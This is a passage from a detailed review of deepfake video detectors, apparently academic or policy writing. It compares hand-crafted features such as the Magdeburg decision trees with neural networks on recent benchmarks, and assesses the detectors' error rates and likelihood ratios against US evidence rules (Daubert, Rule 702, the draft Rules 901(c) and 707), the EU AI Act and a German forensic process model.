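Detectors that use hand-crafted features can still learn shortcuts. The Magdeburg decision trees learned opposite rules about missing faces when trained on different video collections. Siegel and colleagues could find this shortcut by reading the trees, whereas Dong and colleagues needed a special experiment to find theirs.

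### Networks on recent fakes

Most of the results above come from studies published between 2020 and 2023 and involve older forgery software. They are now mainly of historical interest, for both networks and hand-crafted features. Researchers have since tested networks on social media material and on output from current video generators.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) contains 45 hours of video, along with audio and still images, that people encountered online in 2024. The material comes from 88 websites and is in 52 languages. The leading open-source detectors had a lower AUC on this material than on earlier benchmarks, by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors and models trained further on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90%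 accuracy on this benchmark.

*Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* similarly reports that detectors scoring up to 99.6% on FaceForensics++ do far worse on DeepFake-MIX, a benchmark selected from more than 50,000 clips. The paper also examines how the detectors respond to covered faces, lighting, and head position and movement, most of which hardly vary in the Magdeburg footage.

Other benchmarks concentrate on new generators. *DF26* (2026) tests two networks that analyze changes over time. Their AUCs fell from 0.943 and 0.923 on Celeb-DF++, the 2025 benchmark of face forgeries, to 0.498 and 0.631 on DF26. Videos generated from a starting image were harder to detect than those generated from text alone, both for detectors and for people.

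*FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) applied twelve detectors designed for still images to frames from generated videos. Ten did worse on these frames than on still images, and the AUC of one fell from 0.922 to 0.554. The highest AUC on the video frames was 0.718. Motion blur, changes in resolution and video compression explain much of the decline.

The results are worse still for generated footage of crises. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tests seven detectors on videos from nine sources. In 26 of the 63 pairings of detector and source, the AUC was below 0.5, worse than guessing. With each detector set to flag 5% of real videos, the detectors caught on average 6.0% to 7.5% of the fakes from open-source generators and 2.8% to 6.4% of those from commercial ones, compared with the 5% that random flagging would catch.

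Many of these fakes differ from those the detectors were designed to catch. A face-swap detector that fails on a fully generated scene may still work on face swaps. Networks also do well on some newer face forgeries, with the lip-sync detectors reaching AUCs of 0.97 and above. But an investigator may not know which kind of fake a video is, and so may not know which test result applies.

The failures of neural networks do not make hand-crafted features more accurate. Siegel and colleagues' trees have no published results on these benchmarks, and the reasons for most of their measurements do not apply to fully generated video. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) list five assumptions behind current detectors, including that synthetic faces cannot reproduce blink timing, steady gaze or a pulse. They conclude that the first four are becoming less reliable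 as generators improve, and that the fifth, that traces of forgery survive distribution, is undermined by compression and re-encoding.

They also explain why even a good detector can be unreliable when fakes are rare. In their example, 100 of 100,000 calls are attacks, and a defence stops 90% of the attacks while letting 99% of genuine calls through. It therefore stops 90 attacks and 999 genuine calls, so only 8.3% of the calls it stops are attacks. The AUC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

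The same calculation gives a worse result for the Magdeburg mouth detector. At its best, on familiar Celeb-DF videos, it caught 97.5% of fakes and cleared 91.67% of real videos. If one video in a thousand were fake, only about 1.2% of its "fake" verdicts would be correct. Removing a video would require much stronger evidence than the detector's verdict, although the proportion of fakes is presumably higher among disputed videos.

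### Networks with hand-crafted inputs

Siegel and colleagues suggested combining expert-defined features with learned ones to make detection both interpretable and accurate. In *KLASSify to Verify*, Kukanov and Ng (2025) built such a system for a competition on partly altered videos. The competition's data set, AV-Deepfake1M++, contains more than two million videos. The altered passages last 0.33 seconds on average, about the length of a short word.

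For the picture, the system calculates eight measurements in each frame, in four groups:

1. The sharpness of the mouth region.
2. The amount of change between frames in the rest of the face, which may stay unnaturally still when a program alters only the mouth.
3. The change in the mouth's colour from frame to frame.
4. The mouth's height-to-width ratio and four measures of its movement: speed, acceleration, the smoothness of the acceleration, and departures from a steady path.

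A small network with 124,000 adjustable weights receives these numbers and their changes over time. A much larger network analyzes the sound. The system converts both scores to comparable probabilities and uses the higher one.

| Version | AUC on validation videos | AUC on test videos |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth sharpness and stillness of the face | 0.843 | 0.693 |
| With mouth colour added | 0.855 | 0.720 |
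| With mouth shape and movement added | 0.884 | 0.731 |
| Sound only | 0.997 | 0.829 |
| Sound and picture together | 0.980 | 0.928 |

Most of the visual detector's performance comes from the first two measurements. Mouth colour adds 2.7 points on the test videos, and the five measures of shape and movement together add only 1.1. The Magdeburg trees similarly used detail in the mouth but not its speed. Kukanov and Ng report that the eight measurements performed about 18% better than the competition's Xception baseline, which processes the pictures directly.

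The drop between validation and test looks like poor generalization, but the mix of fakes may explain most of it. On the validation videos, Kukanov and Ng scored each detector only on alterations to its own channel. On the test videos, a detector had to find all fakes, including those altered only in the other channel. In the validation set, these make up a third of the fakes. If the test set has the same mix and the visual detector can only guess when the picture is genuine, its expected AUC is

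(2/3 × 0.884) + (1/3 × 0.5) = 0.756

The actual figure was 0.731. For sound, the same calculation gives 0.831, almost exactly the 0.829 that Kukanov and Ng measured.

This also explains why adding the picture raised the AUC from 0.829 to 0.928. Each detector could catch fakes that the other could not. Taking the higher score suits such detectors slightly better than averaging, which gave 0.920. There was less to gain from combining the three Magdeburg detectors because they all examined the same swapped faces.

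The hand-crafted measurements were less useful for finding the altered passages. The overlap between predicted and actual passages was 0.114, compared with 0.147 for a large baseline system and 0.354 for Kukanov and Ng's sound detector.

Other hybrids add frequency measurements, which compare the coarse and fine patterns in a picture. The best system in *Enhanced Deep Learning DeepFake Detection Integrating Handcrafted Features* used separate networks for the colour picture and its discrete cosine transform and kept the lower of their scores. It was more accurate than colour alone, including across collections. It also outperformed versions with error level analysis, the discrete Fourier transform, singular value decomposition, or a set of noise filters from research on hidden messages.

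Baek, Anwaar and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Complementary-Cue Fusion for Robust Video Face Forgery Detection*, likewise report that a single network with two added hand-crafted cues was more accurate than much larger designs. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (2026) also treats frequency patterns as complementary to the visible picture.

A stricter experiment showed no such benefit. Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, added two frequency measurements to a small image network and fixed their rules for judging success before running the comparisons. At first, the extended system scored 3.66 AUC points lower than the plain network on heavily compressed video. When they checked their work, they found that they had trained the two systems differently. With the plain network's training procedure,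 the extended system recovered the lost points but did not detectably outperform the plain network.

The frequency measurements contained useful information, since they reached an AUC of 0.853 on their own under heavy compression. Aliyev and Rustamov could not tell whether the plain network had already learned this information from the picture or the combined system had failed to use it.

The training videos had a clearer effect. Training the plain network on real video compression instead of JPEG compression of similar quality raised its AUC by 7.48 points on heavily compressed videos. Aliyev and Rustamov tested mainly fakes from 2019 and 2020, so frequency measurements might still help with newer fakes. But their first result shows that a difference in training can look like an effect of the added features, so a hybrid's lead is convincing only if the plain network was trained equally well.

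### Data and computing power

The Magdeburg decision trees were trained on only 110 to 1,070 videos. Siegel and colleagues cite a study of liver scans in which hand-crafted features beat a neural network when training data were scarce, and this advantage changed as the training set grew.

However, a short list of features does not always mean a small training set. Kukanov and Ng trained their tiny visual network on a selection from 1.1 million videos.

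Training a large image network usually requires graphics processors. Bondi and colleagues used a workstation with several of them, while an ordinary computer can train a decision tree on 37 numbers per video. Siegel and colleagues expect both approaches to be fast once trained. Most of the work in their system is preparing the video, because the system has to find the face and place 68 landmarks in every frame. A 14-second clip at 25 frames a second has 350 frames, whereas Bondi and colleagues' network needed 32.

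## Admissibility in United States courts

Siegel and colleagues designed their measurements partly for court, where an expert witness has to explain how a method works. In the United States, the party that calls the expert must also convince the judge that the method is reliable before a jury can hear evidence based on it. Reliability depends heavily on how often the method is wrong.

### From Frye to Rule 702

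In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court refused to admit the result of a lie detector test because the technique lacked general acceptance in its field. Kraetzer and colleagues, who stress that they are computer scientists without legal training, describe what followed. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in effect since 1975, had replaced the Frye test and that trial judges must act as gatekeepers against unreliable expert evidence. Some state courts, including those of New York and Pennsylvania, still apply a version of Frye.

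The Supreme Court suggested five criteria for judging a scientific method:

1. whether anyone can test it, and has done so
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication
3. its known or potential error rate
4. whether standards and controls govern its use
5. whether the scientific community generally accepts it

Judges may adapt this list to the case. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the gatekeeping duty to all expert testimony, so it also covers a video analyst who relies on experience instead of software.

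Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the binding requirements for expert testimony. A qualified expert may testify if the testimony will help the judge or jury, is based on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements.

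Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that many courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight. They let the jury hear doubtful testimony and decide how much to believe. Under the amended rule, a judge who doubts that a deepfake detector is reliable should exclude its result. The "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the testimony, so the expert does not have to show that the disputed video is probably fake.

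### The five criteria applied to detectors

| Criterion | Magdeburg detectors | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers can test the verdicts, and can test most features against a written expectation | Researchers can test the verdicts, but need special experiments to find out what the network measures |
| Peer review and publication | Journal articles describe the features, but not the trees' thresholds | Many articles exist, but a company may keep its design and training data secret |
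| Error rate | Known for three small collections; close to guessing on many unfamiliar videos | Known for many collections; low on familiar videos, often high on recent fakes |
| Standards and controls | No established standard | No established standard |
| General acceptance | Few researchers use such features | Most researchers use networks, but mainly in the laboratory |

The hand-crafted detectors have a modest advantage on the testing criterion, which Kraetzer and colleagues take to mean that evidence must be able to refute the method. The prediction that fakes show less detail in the teeth meets that standard, but almost any result would have fitted some of the other expectations. A network's verdicts can also be tested, even if nobody knows what the network measures, just as a clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone understands how.

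Estimating a detector's error rate requires testing it on real videos as well as fakes. Kraetzer and colleagues criticize the tests of the blink detector DeepVision for using too few fakes and not measuring false alarms. An expert could easily explain to a court how DeepVision uses blinks to detect fakes, but could not say how often it flags a genuine video as fake.

Deepfake analysts have no equivalent to ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification), the established procedure for fingerprint examiners. Small choices, such as which of the two published limits a laboratory uses for the blink detector's noise feature, can change a verdict.

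General acceptance is also a problem for both kinds of detector. *Media Forensics Considerations on DeepFake Detection with Hand-Crafted Features* describes the whole field as far from ready for court. A year later, Kraetzer and colleagues wrote that only very specific methods in media forensics sufficiently met the Daubert criteria. The popularity of neural networks among researchers does not show that forensic scientists accept their results as evidence.

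None of the five criteria requires a method to be interpretable. Interpretability helps most with the last requirement of Rule 702, that the expert applied the method reliably to the case. With the mouth detector, for example, the expert can check the landmarks in the frames that determined the result, and discard the result if the person never shows their teeth.

The same checks help the expert prepare for cross-examination. But readable rules also help the opposing lawyer, who could ask why the trees learned opposite rules about missing faces. The expert could cite camera angles as the reason, but that would not make the trees' classification more reliable.

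### What a "fake" verdict is worth

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a "fake" verdict multiplies the odds that a video is fake. The mouth detector trained and tested on Celeb-DF (S9) flagged 97.5% of the fakes and 8.33% of the real videos, so its likelihood ratio was 97.5/8.33, or about 11.7. When the detector was trained on TIMIT-DF instead (S3), the ratio was 72.5/59.17, or only about 1.2.

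A judge or juror would take the starting odds from other evidence, such as who supplied the recording and whether a witness saw the event.

| Probability of a fake before the verdict | After a "fake" verdict with a ratio of 11.7 | After a "fake" verdict with a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 12% |
| 50% | 92% | 55% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% |

An expert relying on S9 could testify that the detector flagged 117 of 120 fake videos and 10 of 120 real ones, so it flagged fakes about twelve times as often. The expert should not say that the disputed video is twelve times as likely to be fake as real. That would be true only if the two had been equally likely before considering the detector's result, and estimating those odds is not the expert's job.

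The figure of 11.7 is also imprecise because it depends on only ten false alarms. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 21, and it would be wider if several test videos showed the same person.

A more serious problem is that a disputed video will hardly ever come from Celeb-DF. To use the higher ratio, the expert would have to show that the video resembles those in Celeb-DF in its lighting, compression and suspected method of forgery. Without such evidence, the cross-dataset results are a better guide. The interval for S3 runs from just above 1 to about 1.5. In the reverse pairing, where the detector is trained on Celeb-DF and tested on TIMIT-DF, the ratio is 1.9. The expert would then have to say that the detector's verdict adds little, and that in one test the detector flagged most of the genuine videos.

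A judge could still find a ratio of 1.2 relevant, since relevant evidence only has to make a fact slightly more or less probable. Rule 702 is stricter, and a detector that flags 71 of 120 real videos as fake would have difficulty meeting it.

The same calculation applies to neural networks, and it can't be done from an AUC alone. The seven networks tested on generated crisis footage had average detection rates between 2.8% and 7.5% at a 5% false alarm rate. Dividing the detection rates by the false alarm rate gives ratios from about 0.6 to 1.5. When the ratio is below 1, a "fake" verdict is slightly better evidence that the video is real than that it is fake.

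Forensic practitioners have asked for this kind of reporting. Kraetzer and colleagues quote a task group on digital and multimedia evidence from the Organization of Scientific Area Committees, a US body that works on forensic standards. The group wants examiners to develop ways to measure how strongly a digital trace supports a conclusion, and to study how to communicate the result to those who decide cases. It also acknowledges that the discipline has struggled to show that its techniques are scientific enough. A score such as "87% fake" would not meet these aims unless the expert could say how often genuine videos receive the same score.

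Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, who helped develop the lip-closure test, thinks deepfakes are now good enough to evade tools he created. An error rate measured on older fakes may therefore be out of date by the time an expert presents it in court.

### How camera identification passed a Daubert hearing

A different media-forensic method, which links photographs to a particular camera, is an example of stronger evidence. It passed a Daubert hearing in a federal court in Alabama in *United States v. Railey* (2011).

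Manufacturing differences make some pixels in a camera's sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others, which leaves a faint pattern in every picture. An examiner estimates the pattern by filtering the scenes out of many pictures from a known camera and averaging what remains. A computer then measures how closely the pattern matches the noise in the disputed picture.

Two years before the hearing, Goljan, Fridrich and Filler published a test on more than a million Flickr photographs from 6,896 cameras. At their chosen threshold, the method missed 2.4% of true matches and produced a false match in about one of every 42,000 comparisons. Those rates give a likelihood ratio of about 40,000, compared with 11.7 for the mouth detector at its best.

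Like the Magdeburg features, the camera sensor pattern is a measurement that experts defined in advance and can explain. But the sensor pattern also had a physical cause that researchers understood and a low error rate measured on thousands of devices, whereas Siegel and colleagues used 1,420 videos from three collections to study the Magdeburg features. Even a much larger deepfake test would go out of date sooner than the camera test, because forgers keep changing their software, while a camera's sensor pattern changes little over time.

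### What courts have done with deepfake claims

Two recent cases were decided on other evidence of authenticity, without a detector's score. In *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided on October 9, 2026, the defendant argued that a video might be a deepfake. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) summarizes the ruling. A woman had received the video, which showed someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing and her body, and identified the defendant by a distinctive tattoo on his hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video and could not establish the file's history.

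The defence argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how the recording was made. The court disagreed, holding that distinctive details and surrounding circumstances can authenticate a recording. The defence also objected that the video was a copy and that AI can produce convincing fabrications. Iowa generally allows copies unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. The defence cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video, so the court upheld the conviction.

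A blink or mouth detector would have had little to measure in this video, because the woman was asleep and she identified the man by his hand. Her knowledge of the room and the people in it was the evidence that mattered.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), Judge Victoria Kolakowski examined the faces in videos that the plaintiffs had submitted to a California court. The videos supposedly showed a witness, Geri Haas, and the plaintiffs had asked the court to decide the case without a trial. Kolakowski grew suspicious of several exhibits and ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about them under oath. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her findings that the people in two of the videos lacked expression, spoke in a monotone and did not pause where a speaker normally would. She also found that their mouths did not match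 the words and that the footage appeared to loop.

Kolakowski compared these videos with another exhibit that appeared to show the real Haas. The accent, gestures and facial expressions were very different, so she concluded that the two videos were deepfakes. She also found that someone had inserted a man into a picture from a doorbell camera. The man was in colour but the background was in black and white, and his lighting and sharpness did not match it either.

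These are visual versions of the cues that the mouth and foreground detectors try to measure. A party can see and dispute them without understanding any software. But nobody measured how often a judge would find the same oddities in a genuine video with a nervous speaker or poorly synchronized sound. The comparison with another recording of Haas made the finding stronger than a judgement about a stiff face alone would have been.

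According to Berman, one plaintiff stated under oath that someone had used AI in the videos, and blamed Haas for supplying them. Judge Kolakowski did not believe that explanation because the metadata listed the camera as an iPhone 6 Plus, a model too old to run Apple's AI features. The metadata also contained entries that cameras do not normally add, such as a copyright claim, which made her suspect later editing.

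Kolakowski dismissed the case permanently but decided against referring the plaintiffs for criminal prosecution. She remained suspicious of four other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyze them. Even with an inexpensive detector, the judge would need someone to establish its error rate on similar material.

How judges would treat a detector's verdict is still largely untested. US Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) includes testimony citing a November 2025 memorandum that found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered as evidence. Deepfake disputes are also rare in federal courts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had encountered one, though that count would not include undetected fakes.

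### The draft rule on deepfakes

Under the present Rule 901, a party authenticates a video by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. Furman's committee has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for claims that someone used generative AI to fabricate an item. It has two steps:

1. The party challenging the video must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is a fabrication.
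2. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the video must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

A general warning about deepfakes would fail at the first step, much as it did in *Amyda*. The committee's explanatory note discusses the "liar's dividend", the advantage a dishonest party gains when people come to doubt all recordings. It cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a court overturned a judgment because a defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

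Unreliable detectors could weaken this safeguard. At the error rates from S3, the mouth detector would label a genuine video fake 59% of the time and the blink detector 67%. A party free to try several programs could usually find one that called a genuine video fake. Judges would need to ask how often a detector gives false alarms before letting its verdict trigger an inquiry.

The evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not bind judges when they decide preliminary questions about admissibility. A judge might therefore consider a detector's result when deciding whether a video is authentic, even if Rule 702 would keep that result from the jury, so an understandable error rate matters even when no jury will hear the result.

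### The draft rule on AI output

The committee has also drafted Rule 707, which concerns evidence that a party acknowledges is the output of AI. Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on a detector, but a party might instead offer the result through an employee who ran the program without knowing how it works. Rule 707 would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to that result. The revised draft would also require advance notice and, ordinarily, an expert to explain the system.

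The draft's definition of AI includes programs that make predictions for goals set by people. This appears to cover decision trees as well as neural networks, so the Magdeburg detectors would not be exempt from the rule just because their models are human-readable.

According to the committee's note, if nobody can explain how a program reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert could overcome this problem by explaining how the program was trained and presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. The note has no similar exception for a method that is easy to explain but often wrong. If courts adopted this approach, they could accept evidence from an opaque network if it was shown to be accurate, but the blink detector's readable rules could not make up for its false alarms.

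Under the note, judges should also consider whether the training data represent the case at hand, whether developers validated the system under similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators had access to it. The difference between 11.7 and 1.2 shows why similar conditions matter. Independent evaluators could examine a published decision tree more easily than a commercial network that its owner keeps secret, but Siegel and colleagues did not print their trees.

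Neither draft is law. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment on Rule 707, with the Justice Department opposed. The comment period ended in February 2026. Furman reports that some commenters thought the rule was premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether validation studies could ever replace an expert.

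In May 2026, the committee revised Rule 707 but decided not to publish the new version yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee also held back the deepfake rule because courts had encountered so few examples, but it kept refining the wording so it could act quickly if the problem grew.

The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether either rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project. For now, federal judges have to assess a deepfake detector under Rule 702 and the Daubert criteria, and a disputed video under the existing Rule 901.

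## European AI law and forensic procedure

A US judge examines a detector when someone offers its result as evidence, while the European Union also regulates the software itself through the AI Act of 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, allows "high-risk" uses under strict conditions, and places few or no conditions on the rest. Kraetzer and colleagues point out that national law governs forensic evidence in Europe, so a German court could reject a detector's result even if the detector complied with the Act.

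### When a detector counts as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 6, which covers law enforcement, includes AI systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence during a criminal investigation or prosecution, whether the authorities or someone acting on their behalf uses them (European Union, 2024).

The original 2021 proposal for the AI Act went further, listing deepfake detection by name among the high-risk law-enforcement uses, as Lorch, Scheler and Riess note in *Compliance Challenges in Forensic Image Analysis Under the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). In *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, the Magdeburg group reports that the European Parliament's 2023 amendments made the classification depend on the circumstances. The group expected strict rules to remain for detectors used in law enforcement and in biometric identification,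 such as remote identity checks.

The European Commission's guidance on the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* page lists examples for point 6. The table adds a private laboratory and a newspaper, two cases that follow from the wording.

| Use of the software | High-risk under point 6? |
|---|---|
| Police check whether CCTV footage or a phone recording offered as evidence is a deepfake | Yes |
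| A private laboratory does the same for the police | Yes |
| Police sort child abuse images into new, known and deepfake pictures to decide what to examine first | No |
| Police sharpen a picture or recover a deleted one | No |
| Software sorts files before an authenticity check, without affecting its result | Exempt |
| A newspaper checks a video from a reader | No |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose. A provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human who approves each verdict, or by dividing the system into parts, because components that jointly influence a decision count as one system. If a company sold the Magdeburg detectors to the police, the three decision trees and the vote that combines them would therefore be classified as a single system. The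 trees' readability would not exempt them, because classification depends on purpose.

### Postponement to December 2027

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act before then. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for Annex III uses, including law enforcement, to 2 December 2027.

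The lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. A high-risk system that conforms to a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The European Commission's guidelines, published in draft for comment on 19 May 2026, are also unfinished.

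### Do the duties favour hand-crafted features?

Lorch and colleagues summarize the main duties of the 2021 draft. Legislators amended the draft before adopting it, so the table shows the substance of each duty, not its binding wording. The last column applies the duties to the Magdeburg detectors.

| Duty | Requirement in the 2021 draft | Position of the Magdeburg detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 13) | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Good: a person can follow every test in a tree |
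| Human oversight (Article 14) | A person can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and resist relying on it too much | Good: an examiner can check the landmarks and the decisive frames |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The system performs well enough for its purpose, tolerates faults and resists attack | Poor: many false alarms on unfamiliar videos, and no tests against a forger trying to evade detection |
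| Risk management and testing (Article 9) | The provider identifies, documents and reduces foreseeable risks | Mixed: tests on nine pairings of collections, but no study of individual errors |
| Data (Article 10) | Data sets are relevant, representative, complete and free of error, and someone has examined them for bias | Poor: small collections of well-lit faces |

Hand-crafted features help with the first two duties and do little for the others. The data duty may expose a weakness in them, because the blink detector may classify narrow eyes as closed and the foreground detector treats a smooth face as a possible sign of a deepfake. Lorch and colleagues cite early evidence that deepfake detectors tend to misjudge people with skin diseases or very smooth faces. Siegel and colleagues did not report error rates for different groups of people. Because the features are readable, an expert can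 at least predict who might be misjudged and test for it.

### The Magdeburg group's fifteen requirements

The Magdeburg group drew up a longer list in 2024. It compared the 2021 proposal and the 2023 amendments with guidance from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), UNESCO, NIST and Interpol, and derived 15 requirements in five categories:

| Category | Requirements |
|---|---|
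| IT systems and compliance | Risk management; cybersecurity; data protection; reliability, safety and running time; accountability and human control |
| Algorithms and their training | Transparency of the algorithm; ability of outsiders to audit and explain it |
| User interface | Usability and accessibility |
| Decisions | Accuracy, stated confidence and reproducibility; fairness; interpretability of each decision; transparency towards the people affected and their ability to challenge a decision |
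| External influences | Legal conditions; human, social and environmental well-being; ethical guidelines |

By the group's own comparison, four of the 15 have no counterpart in the Act. They are reliability, usability, well-being and ethical guidelines.

The Magdeburg group requires every decision to be interpretable and explainable, with an estimate of confidence, and links this requirement to Article 14 of the Act. But in Lorch and colleagues' summary, Article 14 requires only that a person can interpret the output correctly and disregard it if necessary. An examiner might be able to do both with a network whose inner workings nobody can explain. The case for hand-crafted features therefore looks stronger under the group's requirements than under the Act.

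The difference matters because the four researchers say they have no legal training and offer only a layman's interpretation of the law. Lorch and colleagues' team included a member of a criminal law research unit, but they also worked from a draft.

The group also applies NIST's distinction between self-interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. It had already built an interface for its decision trees that shows the examiner every feature a tree considered and how each one influenced the verdict. It considers this approach less suitable for neural networks, whose features are far more numerous and abstract, and suggests heatmaps as a plausibility check for them. The heatmap for a blink detector, for example, should highlight the eyes.

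Neither kind of explanation suits everyone. The group distinguishes the forensic expert, the data scientist, the lawyer and the person affected by the verdict, and doubts that a person without technical knowledge can always get a meaningful explanation. It proposes a questionnaire to measure how well explanations work, with ten questions from an existing scale for rating explanations and five new ones. The new questions include whether the algorithm is published, whether repeating the analysis gave the same result, and whether the operator could explain the decision to the person affected.

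The questionnaire has no scoring system yet, and it measures opinions. The group cites a critic who considers such ratings unreliable because people tend to favour explanations that confirm what they already believe. The group also acknowledges that human oversight carries a similar risk, since an examiner who misreads an explanation can change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

### Where the Act leaves room for neural networks

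The Commission's expert group wanted people to be able to understand and trace a system's predictions. The 2021 draft requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent", a weaker standard that Lorch and colleagues think leaves room for neural networks.

A network would still need extensive documentation. Under the draft, the provider must supply a manual stating the system's purpose, expected accuracy, the conditions known to reduce that accuracy, and the kind of input it needs. Technical documents must describe how and why the provider built the system. For a deepfake detector, the provider might warn in the manual that the error rate doubles on heavily compressed video or that nobody has tested the system on lip-syncing.

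The harder condition is that the operator must be able to disregard a wrong verdict, which requires some sign that it may be wrong. Lorch and colleagues suggest two aids: heatmaps and a detector that reports its own uncertainty. They do not rely on heatmaps to explain every verdict, but a map that highlights the wall behind a person shows that something has failed. A detector that reports its uncertainty would let the operator know when a video is unlike anything in the training data. In 2022 they knew of no such detector for deepfakes.

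The Magdeburg trees lack this second aid too, because each returns only a verdict. A C4.5 tree could supply a rough probability, since the training videos that ended on the same branch were usually a mix of real and fake. But that probability would describe the training videos and could be badly wrong for others.

For testing, Lorch and colleagues recommend an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. A provider might claim that a detector works on phone videos, argue that the test set represents them, and attach the error rates. A provider can make such an argument equally well for a decision tree or a neural network. Lorch and colleagues regard the Magdeburg detectors as suitable where traces of forgery are strong, but expect neural networks to do better once resizing and compression have weakened them. A well-documented network could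 therefore be the safer choice where the law requires accuracy.

### One video in the German process model

The Act regulates the tool, while a forensic process model sets out the steps of an investigation. The Magdeburg group builds on a guideline that the BSI last updated in 2011, partly to bring consistency across Germany's 35 police agencies. The guideline has six phases, and the first takes place before any incident. Other countries divide the work differently. Norway's model, for example, has five phases and treats advance preparation as a separate activity.

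To adapt the model to images and video, the group treats each step of the analysis as a box with defined connections for input, output, settings and log entries, plus a trained model if the step needs one. It also sorts the data passing through these connections into eight types.

Suppose German police receive a 14-second clip in which a man appears to threaten a neighbour, and the man says the clip is a deepfake. The table applies the six phases to this case, with the eight data types in italics.

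| Phase | What happens | What the examiners record |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic preparation | Before any case, the laboratory trains and tests the three trees, sets the weights for the vote and trains its staff | The trees (*model data*), settings (*parameter data*) and test results |
| Operational preparation | After the clip arrives, an examiner checks that it suits the method and loads the prepared trees and weights | Camera, resolution and lighting (*contextual data*) |
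| Data gathering | The examiner secures the original file and makes a working copy | The clip (*digital input data*), with a digital fingerprint of the file and the time of each transfer (*chain-of-custody and report data*) |
| Data investigation | The software extracts the frames, places the landmarks and calculates the 37 features | Cropped frames (*processed media data*) and feature values (*examination data*) |
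| Data analysis | The trees classify the clip, the vote combines their verdicts, and the examiner compares the result with the decisive frames and other evidence | Verdicts, vote total and any doubts (more *examination data*) |
| Documentation | The examiner writes the report for the court | The report and the complete case record; technical notes such as memory use stay separate (*log data*) |

Documentation also runs alongside the other five phases. The group adds a path from the final report back to strategic preparation so the laboratory can learn from each case.

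Suppose the laboratory uses trees and weights from Celeb-DF, and the mouth and foreground detectors classify the clip as fake while the blink detector classifies it as real. The two "fake" votes have a combined weight of 0.403 + 0.302 = 0.705, which exceeds the threshold of 0.65, so the combined verdict is "fake". The report should add that in the preparation phase, on unfamiliar videos from TIMIT-DF, the same rule flagged 454 of 640 fakes but also 156 of 430 real videos. A "fake" verdict therefore only about doubles the odds that a video is fake.

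These records let another expert repeat the analysis. The recorded settings would show, for example, whether the laboratory fixed its threshold before it received the clip or adjusted it afterwards. The procedure makes errors easier to trace, but it cannot make the verdict more accurate.

### Minimum scores

Strategic preparation should also keep unsuitable detectors out of casework. Kraetzer and colleagues propose a minimum kappa of 0.4 for academic research and well above 0.95 for field use. They adapted a common scale for agreement between raters, on which "fair to good" starts at 0.4. They consider the 0.95 figure obvious and do not derive it.

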